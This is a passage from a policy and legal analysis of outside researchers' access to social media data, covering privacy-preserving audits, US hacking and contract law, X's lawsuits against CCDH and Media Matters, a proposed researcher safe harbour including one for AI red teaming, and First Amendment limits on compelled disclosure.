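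This gives whoever chooses ε a good deal of power. At an ε of 0.01, the noise added to a count of 5,000 would have a standard deviation of about 2,800, and a platform could truthfully say it had shared its data with strong privacy protection. A regulator would be a better judge of the right value than the platform. Facebook has already used differential privacy with researchers. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann note that it cited the GDPR when it agreed to give Social Science One data only in differentially private form.

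### Letting the platform run the queries

The same three researchers propose a way for auditors to test a platform's predictions without seeing anybody's data or the platform's code. They call it platform-supported auditing, and it has four steps:

1. The auditor recruits volunteers whose gender, race or other relevant traits are known, and uploads the list with a piece of trial content, such as an ad for an engineering job.
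2. The platform calculates how relevant its system thinks the ad is to each volunteer, holding constant things like the time of day.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group got each score, adds noise to the counts and returns them.
4. The auditor checks whether equally qualified men and women got similar scores.

The volunteers have consented, which partly answers Jim Harper's objection that mandatory access overrides people's choices. The platform doesn't have to hand over its model. It also doesn't need to learn the volunteers' race, because the auditor can upload each group separately without a label.

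Noise makes the audit bigger. The number of qualified people needed in each group is at least

(8 / α²) × ln(3 × groups × possible scores / δ)

Here α is the largest gap between groups that the auditor will tolerate, δ is the accepted chance of error and ln is the natural logarithm. Without noise, the 8 and the 3 both become 2. For two groups, 100 possible scores, a gap of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, the auditor needs 1,879 people per group with noise and 450 without. An audit with noise typically needs about four times as many people, and never more than 6.34 times as many. Imana and colleagues consider 1,879 realistic because earlier audits have used several thousand people.

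It is realistic only for large gaps. For a gap of 0.05, the same formula gives about 30,000 people per group, or about 7,200 without noise. Most of the difficulty comes from the precision required rather than from privacy.

Another weakness of the example, unrelated to noise, is that it compares the groups one score at a time. Suppose the men's scores are spread evenly from 51 to 100 and the women's from 1 to 50. The system plainly favours men, but it passes easily, because each score goes to 2% of one group and none of the other, a gap of only 0.02. Imana and colleagues mention an alternative that compares the share of each group above a given score. It would catch this bias, since every man and no woman scores above 50. An auditor should use that version, though adding up many noisy counts may require a larger sample.

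Platform-supported auditing was only a design when it was published, but a simpler, related method has been tried. In 2023 the video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers analyse its records of which videos it had shown, without seeing the records. The pilot was part of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against violent extremism online, and used software from the non-profit OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that this method avoided a long legal review. The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Because Dailymotion took part willingly and the result was reassuring, the pilot is weak evidence of how the method would work with a reluctant company.

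A reluctant platform could cheat in a platform-supported audit by running a different system for auditors than for its users or by misreporting the scores. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. Imana and colleagues cite the legal and financial trouble that followed as a reason to expect platforms to be honest, at least where the law requires the audit. But the cheating came to light because outsiders tested the cars on the road. Researchers could run an equivalent check on a platform by buying ads, if the platform allows it.

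## Whether legal protection for researchers could replace a duty to disclose

Outsiders caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests because nobody needs a carmaker's permission to drive its cars with measuring equipment on board. Testing a platform without permission is legally riskier, at least in the United States. Jim Harper would rather remove that risk than force platforms to hand over data. Whether legal protection would be enough depends on how large the legal risk is and how often platforms stop audits by other means.

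### What researchers risk in the United States

A platform that objects to an audit can close the researchers' accounts, sue them for breach of contract or accuse them of hacking.

Closing accounts is the simplest way for a platform to block researchers because it needs no court. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2022 white paper, on the Columbia University website, when Facebook disabled the New York University team's accounts for using an unofficial tool, the team also lost access to Facebook's official tools, the Ad Library API and CrowdTangle.

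The contract risk comes from the terms of service. Facebook's terms banned automated collection and research accounts, banned helping anyone else to use them, and claimed to bind people who had already left. Under terms X introduced in November 2024, anyone who breaks the rules and views more than a million posts in a day owes $15,000 per million, so a researcher who collected 10 million in a day would owe $150,000. According to the white paper, judges might refuse to enforce such terms against research in the public interest, but few researchers can afford to test this in court.

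Researchers also cannot easily get a court ruling beforehand. In 2024 Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, represented by the Knight Institute, asked a court to confirm that he could release a browser extension for Facebook users. The judge dismissed the case as premature because Zuckerman had not yet built the extension.

The hacking risk comes from the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have, and it lets the computer's owner sue them. If breaking a website's rules ends a person's authorisation, then scraping Facebook or lying about your age on a dating site counts as hacking.

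### How judges narrowed the hacking law

Researchers who wanted to use fictitious accounts to test job sites for discrimination first sued the government to find out whether doing so would be a crime. Justice Department testimony had suggested that the government could prosecute people for breaking a site's terms of service even if the harm was trivial. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that breaking a site's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), so he didn't need to decide whether the researchers had a free speech right to run their tests. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, so it reassured researchers but didn't guarantee that they were safe from prosecution.

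The Supreme Court interpreted the CFAA a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for work. The court ruled that this did not violate the law. It treated access as a gate that is either up or down, so people who are allowed to access information don't violate the CFAA by doing so for a bad reason.

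The ruling helps researchers who collect what they are allowed to see, but in a footnote the court declined to say whether a barrier to access must be technical or can be a contract term. The white paper describes how a platform might exploit this gap by rewriting "you may not collect data automatically" as "you may not enter if you collect data automatically". It is also unclear whether the CFAA covers bypassing a rate limit or a CAPTCHA.

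The company hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to sell analysis to employers, and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, thought the CFAA probably didn't apply because anyone could see the profiles without logging in. The court also warned that letting companies control such data risked creating "information monopolies". But later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

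Two 2024 rulings in favour of Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, also weakened the contract argument. In January a judge found that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping by visitors who were not logged in, and Meta dropped its case. In May another judge dismissed X's suit because X was trying to control posts that belonged to its users, which conflicted with federal copyright law. He noted that X was willing to let people copy the posts if they paid. These were also trial court rulings, and it took a company with a commercial interest in scraping and money for lawyers to win them.

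The latest change came from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won an order keeping the agent out. Precedent favored Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after a warning letter, even though users had willingly given it their passwords (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)).

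The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight Institute intervened because researchers use similar tools. They argued in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that scrapers and browser extensions mostly do what a person could do by hand, only faster. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August 2026. The judges wrote that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)).

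The ruling is good news for data donation. If the volunteer is the one who visits Facebook, it is hard to accuse whoever wrote the extension of breaking in. But the judges were deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, and only under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart. The position in late 2026 is roughly this:

| What the researcher does | Risk under the hacking law | Risk under the terms of service |
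|---|---|---|
| Scrapes pages that need no login | Low | Low to moderate; it depends on whether the terms bind visitors without accounts |
| Gives volunteers a browser extension | Low in the western states, less certain elsewhere | Moderate, since terms may forbid helping others to collect data |
| Runs test accounts | Probably low, but no appeals court has settled it | High; most large platforms forbid them |
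| Keeps collecting behind a login after a warning letter | The highest of the four, because of *Power Ventures* | High |

According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, companies will probably rely more on their terms of service. That undermines Harper's plan to amend the CFAA, because judges have already narrowed that law and researchers' remaining legal risk comes mostly from contract law. X has also moved its headquarters to Texas, and its terms now require disputes to be heard in courts there, which don't have to follow Ninth Circuit rulings.

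### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published reports in 2023 on hate speech and misinformation on X. X sued CCDH that July. It accused CCDH of breaking its terms by scraping posts, and called the reports a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, as Courthouse News reported. X also sued the European Climate Foundation, which it said had lent CCDH a login to Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media posts for paying clients.

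X sued for breach of contract rather than defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false. It sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising revenue it said it had lost because of the reports, according to Delaney and O’Brien’s *X Corp. Can’t Weaponize Social Media Platform Terms of Service*.

Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit against CCDH in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". Any loss to X came from what CCDH published, and the scraping itself had cost X very little. Breyer relied partly on California's law against "SLAPPs", lawsuits that punish people for speaking out. Such laws let a judge dismiss a suit early and make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees.

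X appealed, and at the 2026 hearing the judges seemed sceptical. One questioned how X had calculated damages for breach of contract, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). There is no sign of a decision yet. CCDH has won at every stage so far, but it has been a defendant for more than three years.

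### X's suits against Media Matters

In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that X was showing ads for well-known brands next to antisemitic posts. Most of the companies it named stopped advertising on X. On 20 November X sued Media Matters in a federal court in Texas, accusing it of interfering with X's contracts and future business and disparaging the company.

Media Matters had in effect run an audit with a test account, and X attacked the method in its complaint. X said that the account followed only extremists and big brands and kept refreshing its feed until the two appeared together. According to X's records, almost nobody else had seen some of these pairings. The objection is serious because a test account can show that a pairing is possible but not how common it is. X's delivery data would settle that question, but X could quote from the data while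 outsiders could not see it.

The suit has gone much worse for Media Matters than X's other suit did for CCDH. X avoided an anti-SLAPP motion by filing in a federal court in Texas, the Freedom of the Press Foundation explains. Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024 (Fortune (2024)), and since then the two sides have argued mainly about where it should be heard. Media Matters wants it moved to California and says that none of the advertisers X listed was based in Texas. O'Connor refused, partly because Media Matters had asked too late. The Fifth Circuit overturned that refusal in 2025, but he refused again that September (Koenig (2025), *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*). In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit replaced its earlier opinion with *In re Media Matters for America* (2026). It again told the trial court to weigh eight factors, such as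 the cost to witnesses, none of which O'Connor had originally considered.

So almost three years after X sued, the courts have not settled where the trial should be, let alone whether the article was false.

X also sued in other countries, including Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters sued back in California in March 2025, calling the foreign suits "libel tourism" (Michigan Public's *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault* (2025)). It won an order stopping them but lost it that December, because the Ninth Circuit thought Media Matters had waited too long (Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025)).

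By July 2025 Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees in 20 months, including the cost of responding to government investigations, according to the New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025). It had laid off about a dozen people in May 2024, when its president cited "a legal assault on multiple fronts" (TheWrap (2024)). Fox News, citing the Times, reported that the group had toned down its criticism of Musk and that some members wanted it to declare bankruptcy. Media Matters had rich donors, and a university laboratory or local newspaper without them would probably have given up much sooner.

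### The Knight Institute's safe harbour

The Knight Institute wants Congress to give researchers and journalists a defence against such suits if they keep to certain conditions. The white paper includes a draft law, which senators copied almost word for word into an early version of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Under the draft, nobody could sue or prosecute a person for collecting data from a platform if:

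1. the data is publicly available, concerns ads, or belongs to a category that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has added;
2. the person collects it by scraping, data donation or research accounts;
3. the purpose is to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and the person uses the data for nothing else;
4. the person takes reasonable steps to protect users' privacy, and to avoid misleading users if the project involves research accounts;
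5. the project does not materially burden the platform's systems.

"Publicly available" includes posts that people can see only after logging in, so a platform couldn't get around the law by requiring an account. The FTC would write the detailed rules within 180 days, including rules for protecting data from theft. Researchers would need a person's consent before publishing anything that made that person easy to identify, unless the person was an official or other public figure. The largest platforms would report to the FTC each year on whether the privacy rules were working.

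These conditions would exclude the two cases of misuse that platforms have most reason to cite. Cambridge Analytica used its data for campaigning, and University of Zurich researchers used fake accounts to mislead people on Reddit. But under the draft, nobody would approve researchers in advance. They would decide for themselves whether they qualified, and a judge would check only afterwards, if somebody sued.

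The Institute chose to protect projects regardless of who runs them, mostly for the sake of journalists. A freelancer would have the same rights as a professor. The white paper argues that nobody has a good definition of "journalist", and that letting platforms or the government supply one would defeat the purpose. Newsrooms tend to do worse under schemes that vet applicants.

The conditions would still cause newsrooms some trouble. Suppose a reporter uses scraped posts to show that a little-known man in Ohio runs fifty accounts that harass local teachers. He is not an official and probably not a public figure, so the reporter might have to leave out his name or lose the protection.

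The draft also bars the researcher from giving the data to a government entity. The aim is to prevent surveillance, but read literally, the clause would also stop a researcher from sending scraped scam ads to a consumer protection agency. The researcher could still publish the findings, and the agency could read them. ProPublica's published reporting on Facebook's ad targeting, for example, prompted a federal housing discrimination case.

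The draft has other gaps. In 2018 the news site Gizmodo offered readers a tool for studying the friends that Facebook suggested to them. Reporters learned that Facebook was suggesting sex workers to their clients, even though the workers had carefully kept their names and working identities apart. Facebook sent a warning letter. The audit clearly served users' privacy, but friend suggestions are neither public nor ads, so the draft would protect the project only if the FTC had added them. Posts shared only with friends, which appear in most donated feeds, would also be covered only if the FTC had added them.

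The draft also defines a platform as a service where users interact publicly, which covers Facebook and Reddit but probably not search engines. The list of protected methods leaves out buying ads, though the FTC could add it. Paired-ad tests, which have produced the best outside evidence on discrimination, might therefore get no protection.

### A similar proposal for AI systems

People who test chatbots and image generators for faults, including by attacking them on purpose ("red teaming"), also need accounts from the companies whose products they test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts.

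The first promise is not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Many software companies already promise this to people who look for security holes, but those promises often don't cover testing whether a model gives racist answers. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal.

The second is not to close researchers' accounts. AI developers watch for users who try to make their models misbehave, as red teamers do. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator would reproduce stills from films. The paper suggests that independent bodies, such as universities, could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could give reasons for a ban and hear appeals.

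At the start of 2026, permission to test an AI model's safeguards still depended on its developer. OpenAI's terms of use forbade users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbade jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, without prior authorisation. Both companies also gave access to testers they had chosen. Like someone auditing a social network, an independent tester could therefore look for faults with permission or break the rules and hope the company would tolerate it.

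The proposal covers account closures, which the Knight draft would do nothing to stop. But it is a request to companies, which could withdraw their promise after an embarrassing result, whereas the Knight draft would be a law. The proposal also would not produce records of what other people asked a model and what it answered. Burnat and Davidson argue that researchers also need access to the social media platforms where many AI systems operate.

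### What protection would and would not change

Legal protection for researchers would cost platforms little, because they wouldn't have to prepare data, build a clean room or hire anyone to vet applicants. They could also still sue spammers and data brokers.

A safe harbour would help researchers most by making lawsuits less likely and less expensive. As a hypothetical example, if a project has a 4% chance of attracting a lawsuit that costs $2 million to defend, its expected legal cost is $80,000, or 16 times what Imana and colleagues spent on their 2021 job ad experiments. If a safe harbour cut the chance to 1% and the cost to $200,000, the expected cost would fall to $2,000. A small newsroom might still worry about that 1%, because researchers would have to prove in court that they had met the conditions. The draft does not require a platform that loses to pay the researchers' legal fees.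 Adding that requirement, which anti-SLAPP laws include, would be an easy improvement.

But lawsuits are only one of the ways in which platforms stop audits:

| Case | What the company did | What the safe harbour would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica, 2019 | Changed its code | ProPublica could have worked around the change without fear of a suit |
| New York University, 2021 | Sent a warning letter, then closed accounts | The letter would have carried no threat; the accounts would still have closed |
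| Twitter's API, 2023, and CrowdTangle, 2024 | Ended cheap or free access | Nothing, except to make scraping a safer substitute |
| CCDH, 2023 | Sued over scraping | A clear defence, at least for the posts CCDH scraped itself |
| Media Matters, 2023 | Sued over an article | Nothing, since the draft protects collecting data, not publishing conclusions |

The safe harbour would clearly have defeated the company in only one of these cases, CCDH's, and CCDH has been winning without it. The table leaves out the projects that researchers quietly dropped for fear of a lawsuit, and legal protection would help those most.

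The Institute argues that journalists and researchers can often get past technical blocking because they collect far less than the commercial scrapers that platforms build their defences to stop. The draft would protect them when they do, which matters because *Van Buren* left the legality of getting round a barrier in doubt. This is a fair answer for a one-off investigation but a weaker one for a project that has to run every day for years, since a platform can change its code whenever it likes, and each change leaves a gap in the data. Congress could also forbid platforms to close the accounts of qualifying projects, as the AI proposal asks developers to promise. But platforms would then need to know which accounts those were, and could show them a cleaner feed than other users see.

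Legal protection cannot give researchers delivery data such as losing bids and predicted click rates, because platforms never display them for a scraper to collect. Its supporters don't claim otherwise. The white paper also supports a legal duty to disclose, but argues that disclosure could not replace independent collection. The New York University team, for example, found that Facebook's official archive was missing tens of thousands of political ads. The targeting data that Facebook offered researchers stopped on election day in November 2020, so they could not use it to study the ads that ran between then and the attack on the Capitol two months later.

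The people who drafted the safe harbour don't think it could replace a duty to disclose, and the cases support their view, though it could replace part of one. Protected scraping and data donation might reveal what a platform shows people nearly as well as an official API would, and they don't depend on the platform's honesty. But finding out why the platform showed it to them requires the platform's own records. The safe harbour's main advantage is that it doesn't require platforms to hand over anything, which ought to make it the easier law to pass. Senators first published a version of it in 2021, but in April 2026 the Knight Institute was still asking Congress to enact one.

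## Free speech and the risk of government misuse

In the United States, a law that makes platforms hand over information can violate the First Amendment, which stops the government from forcing people and companies to speak as well as from silencing them. States have still passed laws requiring platforms to disclose information, and opponents have challenged many state platform laws in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media*.

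### Two tests for forced disclosure

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. The Second Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, noted that it had upheld calorie counts on menus and warnings about mercury in light bulbs on this basis.

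Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that target speech because of its content, including laws that force people to express a particular message. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which means that no less restrictive rule would work. States rarely pass this test, and some don't try to. New York's lawyers told a judge they would have "a very difficult time" meeting it.

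So most disputes are about which test applies, and they often depend on the meaning of "uncontroversial". In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres post notices about where to get an abortion. Lawfare explains that companies can now argue that even factual disclosures deserve a stricter test if the subject is controversial. That argument could cover almost everything a social network does. But a fact about a controversial subject, such as the number of people who saw an ad about abortion, need not be controversial itself.

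### Political ads in Maryland

The ruling that comes closest to addressing delivery data is the Fourth Circuit's *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019), in which the Post and other newspapers successfully challenged a Maryland law. Maryland passed the law after Russian operatives tried to influence the 2016 election. It required websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish who had paid for each political ad and how much. The sites also had to keep records for state officials to inspect, including the number of impressions and an approximate description of the audience the ad reached or targeted.

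Judge Harvie Wilkinson objected that the law singled out political speech and put the burden on websites that had no stake in the election. Suppose a newspaper earns $200 from a candidate's ad and $200 from a car dealer's, but must spend $250 on records for the candidate's. It loses $50 on the political ad, so it stops accepting them. Google had already stopped hosting state and local election ads in Maryland. The law also did little to stop foreign interference, since the Russians had mostly used unpaid posts, and Maryland could not name one foreign political ad that had run on a news site.

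Wilkinson treated the private inspections as compelled speech too, so a platform could challenge even a duty to share data confidentially. He worried that the state had offered no limit on what it might demand next. But he was writing about officials inspecting newspapers, and expressly declined to discuss social media. He also found that Maryland's law failed even "exacting" scrutiny, which is slightly easier to pass than strict scrutiny. A law that covered every ad on the largest platforms and required them to give the records to academics would avoid most of his objections, though platforms would still have to spend money to comply.

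### Texas, Florida and the Supreme Court

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large platforms from discriminating against conservatives. Both laws required platforms to publish general information about how they moderate posts and to explain individual decisions to the users affected.

In 2022 the federal appeals courts covering Florida and Texas agreed that *Zauderer* was the right test, but disagreed about requiring platforms to explain their moderation decisions. The Eleventh Circuit thought Florida's requirement of a "thorough rationale" would be unduly burdensome, since YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in three months. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas version, partly because platforms already ran similar processes for some kinds of content. Neither court struck down the duty to publish general standards.

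The Supreme Court threw out both appeals judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) because neither court had properly considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a platform that compiles other people's posts according to its own standards is engaging in expression, as a newspaper editor does. Citing *Zauderer*, she told the lower courts to ask whether requiring individual explanations unduly burdens that expression. The general disclosure rules were not before the Court. The appeals rulings that upheld them are no longer binding, although judges still cite their reasoning.

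*Moody* helps platforms resist a duty to explain their choices, but it offers less guidance on records. Kagan's opinion also did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without any content standards. A platform that says its feed gives people what they want, as Facebook told Global Witness its ads do, may find it harder to describe the same feed as an editorial page. In an August 2026 order about design rather than disclosure, a judge rejected arguments by Google, TikTok and Meta that the addictive feed features they offer to minors are protected speech, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had supported California in the case.

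### State-chosen categories in California and New York

A California law went further than those in Texas and Florida. It required large platforms to report twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and drug dealing. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category and what they had done about them. X sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to block these parts of the law.

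Judge Milan Smith, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), wrote that a platform's rules may be commercial speech but its opinions about them are not. Deciding whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation means taking a political position, so he applied strict scrutiny. He thought the state could have used a narrower rule, such as requiring a company to say whether it moderates a category without having to define it, or to disclose a sample of removed posts "without requiring the company to explain why". The court said in a footnote that it was not deciding whether these alternatives would be constitutional, but the second alternative is very close to what a researcher would ask for.

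The Ninth Circuit had ruled similarly a month earlier on a California law that made companies assess the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful material. AEI, a think tank that opposes such laws, quotes the judges' view that the reports would turn businesses into "censors for the State". The ruling would be a problem for a U.S. law that copied the DSA's risk assessments, but it matters less for one that only gives researchers data.

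Law professor Eric Goldman pointed out in a blog post, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), that a New York trial judge had also applied strict scrutiny to a law requiring social networks to publish a policy on how they respond to reports of "hateful conduct". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press opposed the law, arguing that protection for editorial judgment is "virtually absolute".

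In August 2025, the Second Circuit said New York's law would pass the *Zauderer* test if it only required platforms to publish whatever policy they had, because the existence of a policy is uncontroversial even if its content is not. The law would fail if it required platforms to adopt or refer to the state's definition of hateful conduct. The judges asked New York's highest court which reading was correct. According to Freeman (2026), in *Plaintiff Social Media Platforms Brought Suit in Federal Court*, that court chose the narrow reading in June 2026 and added that a network need not respond to users' reports at all. The lawyers Mann and Polster (2026), in *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*, expect the Second Circuit to let the law take effect. They note that a network could seemingly comply by publishing a policy of never responding.

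New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act is much like California's law. In August 2026 John Cronan, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, rejected X's challenge to it. Stempel (2026) reports that Cronan regarded the required information as factual and uncontroversial. That is hard to reconcile with Smith's opinion, though a Manhattan judge doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. If the Second Circuit agrees with Cronan, the Supreme Court will have a good reason to settle the disagreement.

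On 6 November 2025, a federal judge paused a Colorado law that made platforms show young users pop-up warnings about social media (Morrison Foerster, 2025). AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* emphasises that the state had tried to put its own disputed message on the platforms' pages. This was an easier case than a challenge to researcher access would be, because giving researchers data does not make platforms display a state message.

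### What this means for researchers

No American appeals court appears to have ruled on a duty to give data to independent researchers. Defenders of such a duty could argue that giving access is not speech. They could cite a 2006 case in which the Supreme Court let the government require universities to admit military recruiters on the same terms as other employers, because the requirement regulated conduct rather than speech. Platforms would respond by citing a 2011 case in which the Court treated the sale of pharmacy records as speech. They would add that a relevance score is their opinion of a post.

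This last argument is stronger for some data than for others. A count of impressions records something that happened, while a score that combines predicted clicks with a penalty for "low-quality" news is closer to an editorial judgment. Ad delivery is probably the safest subject for a law, because commercial speech gets less protection and the government can point to its existing bans on discrimination in housing and jobs.

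| Duty | How American courts have treated it | How an official could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules the platform already has | Lenient test, if the state does not dictate the topics | Accuse the platform of breaking its own rules |
| Explain each removal to the user | Appeals courts split in 2022; *Moody* sent the question back | Sue over explanations that seem inadequate |
| Define and count "hate speech" or "misinformation" | Strict test in the Ninth Circuit, lenient one before a New York trial judge | Dispute the count, and so the definition |
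| Assess whether lawful posts may harm children | Blocked in California | Call the assessment too mild |
| Let officials inspect records of political ads | Blocked for Maryland newspapers | Investigate advertisers they dislike |
| Give impressions and scores to approved researchers | Apparently no appeals ruling | Approve only friendly researchers, or seize the data |

### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

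The bill that Coons and Cassidy filed in the U.S. Congress in December 2025 contains several of these duties. Researchers would have to belong to an American university or non-profit and work on a non-commercial project in the public interest, so ProPublica could apply but a commercial newspaper probably could not. The bill would limit researchers to data that is necessary and proportionate for the project, and would exclude direct messages, biometric data and precise locations.

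Senator Chris Coons's office said that under an early draft of the bill, the National Science Foundation (NSF) would judge a proposal's scientific merit and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would set the privacy and security rules. The office said the draft would also have barred lawsuits against a platform merely for releasing data to approved researchers, as long as the platform followed those rules. This would answer the platforms' complaint that they get blamed when researchers leak data.

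The bill's vetted access is easier to defend than some of its public disclosure requirements. An ad library that covers all ads avoids Maryland's mistake of singling out political ones. A requirement to publish moderation statistics may survive a court challenge if platforms can use their own categories. A requirement to describe how ranking works is more vulnerable, since a platform could argue that it is being forced to explain its editorial choices. The 2023 version of the bill in the U.S. Congress had a severability section, which lets judges strike down one part and keep the rest.

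Congress has shown little urgency about the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The bill was drafted in 2021, formally introduced in 2022 and reintroduced in 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*. At the start of September 2026, the latest version was still with the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

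### How a duty to disclose could become a means of pressure

Suppose a platform reports that it removed 90% of the hate speech that users flagged. An attorney general checking this figure has to decide which of the flagged posts were hate speech. If he defines it more broadly than the platform does, he will find posts that it wrongly kept, and can accuse it of lying. If he defines it more narrowly, he will find that it removed lawful opinions and inflated its figure. Either way, the platform can most easily protect itself by adopting his definition, which is the mechanism behind Goldman's prediction about editorial decisions.

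Daphne Keller, a Stanford law lecturer and former Google lawyer, favours transparency laws in principle, but she warned in *Platform Transparency and the First Amendment* (2023) that the Texas and Florida laws would give state officials leverage over platforms' rules for lawful speech. She worries more about who enforces a law than about what a company has to publish. In January 2021, days after Twitter banned Donald Trump, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, demanded the company's internal records on content moderation. Twitter sued, but the Ninth Circuit found the case premature because Paxton had not yet tried to enforce the demand. An official can therefore pressure a company for some time before a judge will hear its complaint.

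The misuse Goldman describes is less of a risk with ad delivery data, because checking how many times women saw an ad doesn't require judging the ad. The risk is greater with reports about hate speech, which courts have viewed with the most suspicion.

In the Second Circuit case, a dissenting judge feared that New York could punish a network for applying its own policy inconsistently. The majority replied that the statute ruled out liability for how a network handled any particular complaint, and that the state could fine only knowing violations, not honest mistakes. A legislature can write such limits into any disclosure law, though a company might still choose to please an official rather than spend two years proving that its mistake was honest.

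Paxton already had the power to make his demand to Twitter under an ordinary consumer protection law, so rejecting a new transparency law would not have stopped him. Keller could fairly reply that this is no reason to give him more power.

The best reply is that secrecy helps governments that want to censor. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), states and social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not link the government's pressure to what platforms had done to their own posts. Zuckerberg told the House Judiciary Committee that August that officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, including jokes. Researchers with records of when Meta changed its ranking and which posts lost reach could have tested whether the pressure worked, so people who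 fear government censorship have as much reason to want those records as people who distrust Facebook.

### Pressure from several governments

The clearest recent example of officials using demands for information against lawful speech involves an outside auditor, Media Matters. In November 2023, X sued the group over its report on ads beside antisemitic posts. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of the group the same day and demanded its internal documents, including records of who funded its work on X. Missouri's attorney general followed with a similar demand. A federal judge in Washington blocked both demands in 2024, and an appeals court upheld the order against Paxton in May 2025.

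By then the FTC had made its own demand, as part of an inquiry into whether Media Matters and others had organised advertising boycotts. Another judge blocked it in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting, and the agency appealed. But defending itself was expensive for Media Matters, and the group reportedly softened its criticism of Musk, so a government demand can discourage criticism even when a court blocks it.

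Congress has investigated researchers too. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, demanded records from academics at Stanford and the University of Washington who had tracked false election rumours. Jordan suspected them of helping the government censor conservatives. Stanford cut back its research centre in 2024, saying that the work would continue but that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling research.

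The committee then turned to Europe, and in July 2025 its staff published a report alleging that the DSA imposes foreign censorship on Americans. The staff argued that the largest platforms mostly use one set of rules worldwide, so European demands affect what Americans can post. Gript, an Irish news site, describes the law as a flashpoint between the United States and Europe. The committee's reasoning is plausible for duties to deal with harmful posts, but a duty to share data doesn't require a platform to remove anything.

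The conduct of European officials gives the committee's concerns some support. In August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the DSA, published a letter reminding Musk of his duties under it. The interview was lawful political speech in another country, and a regulator can make a threat without issuing a formal order. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter's timing or wording with its president, and he resigned the next month.

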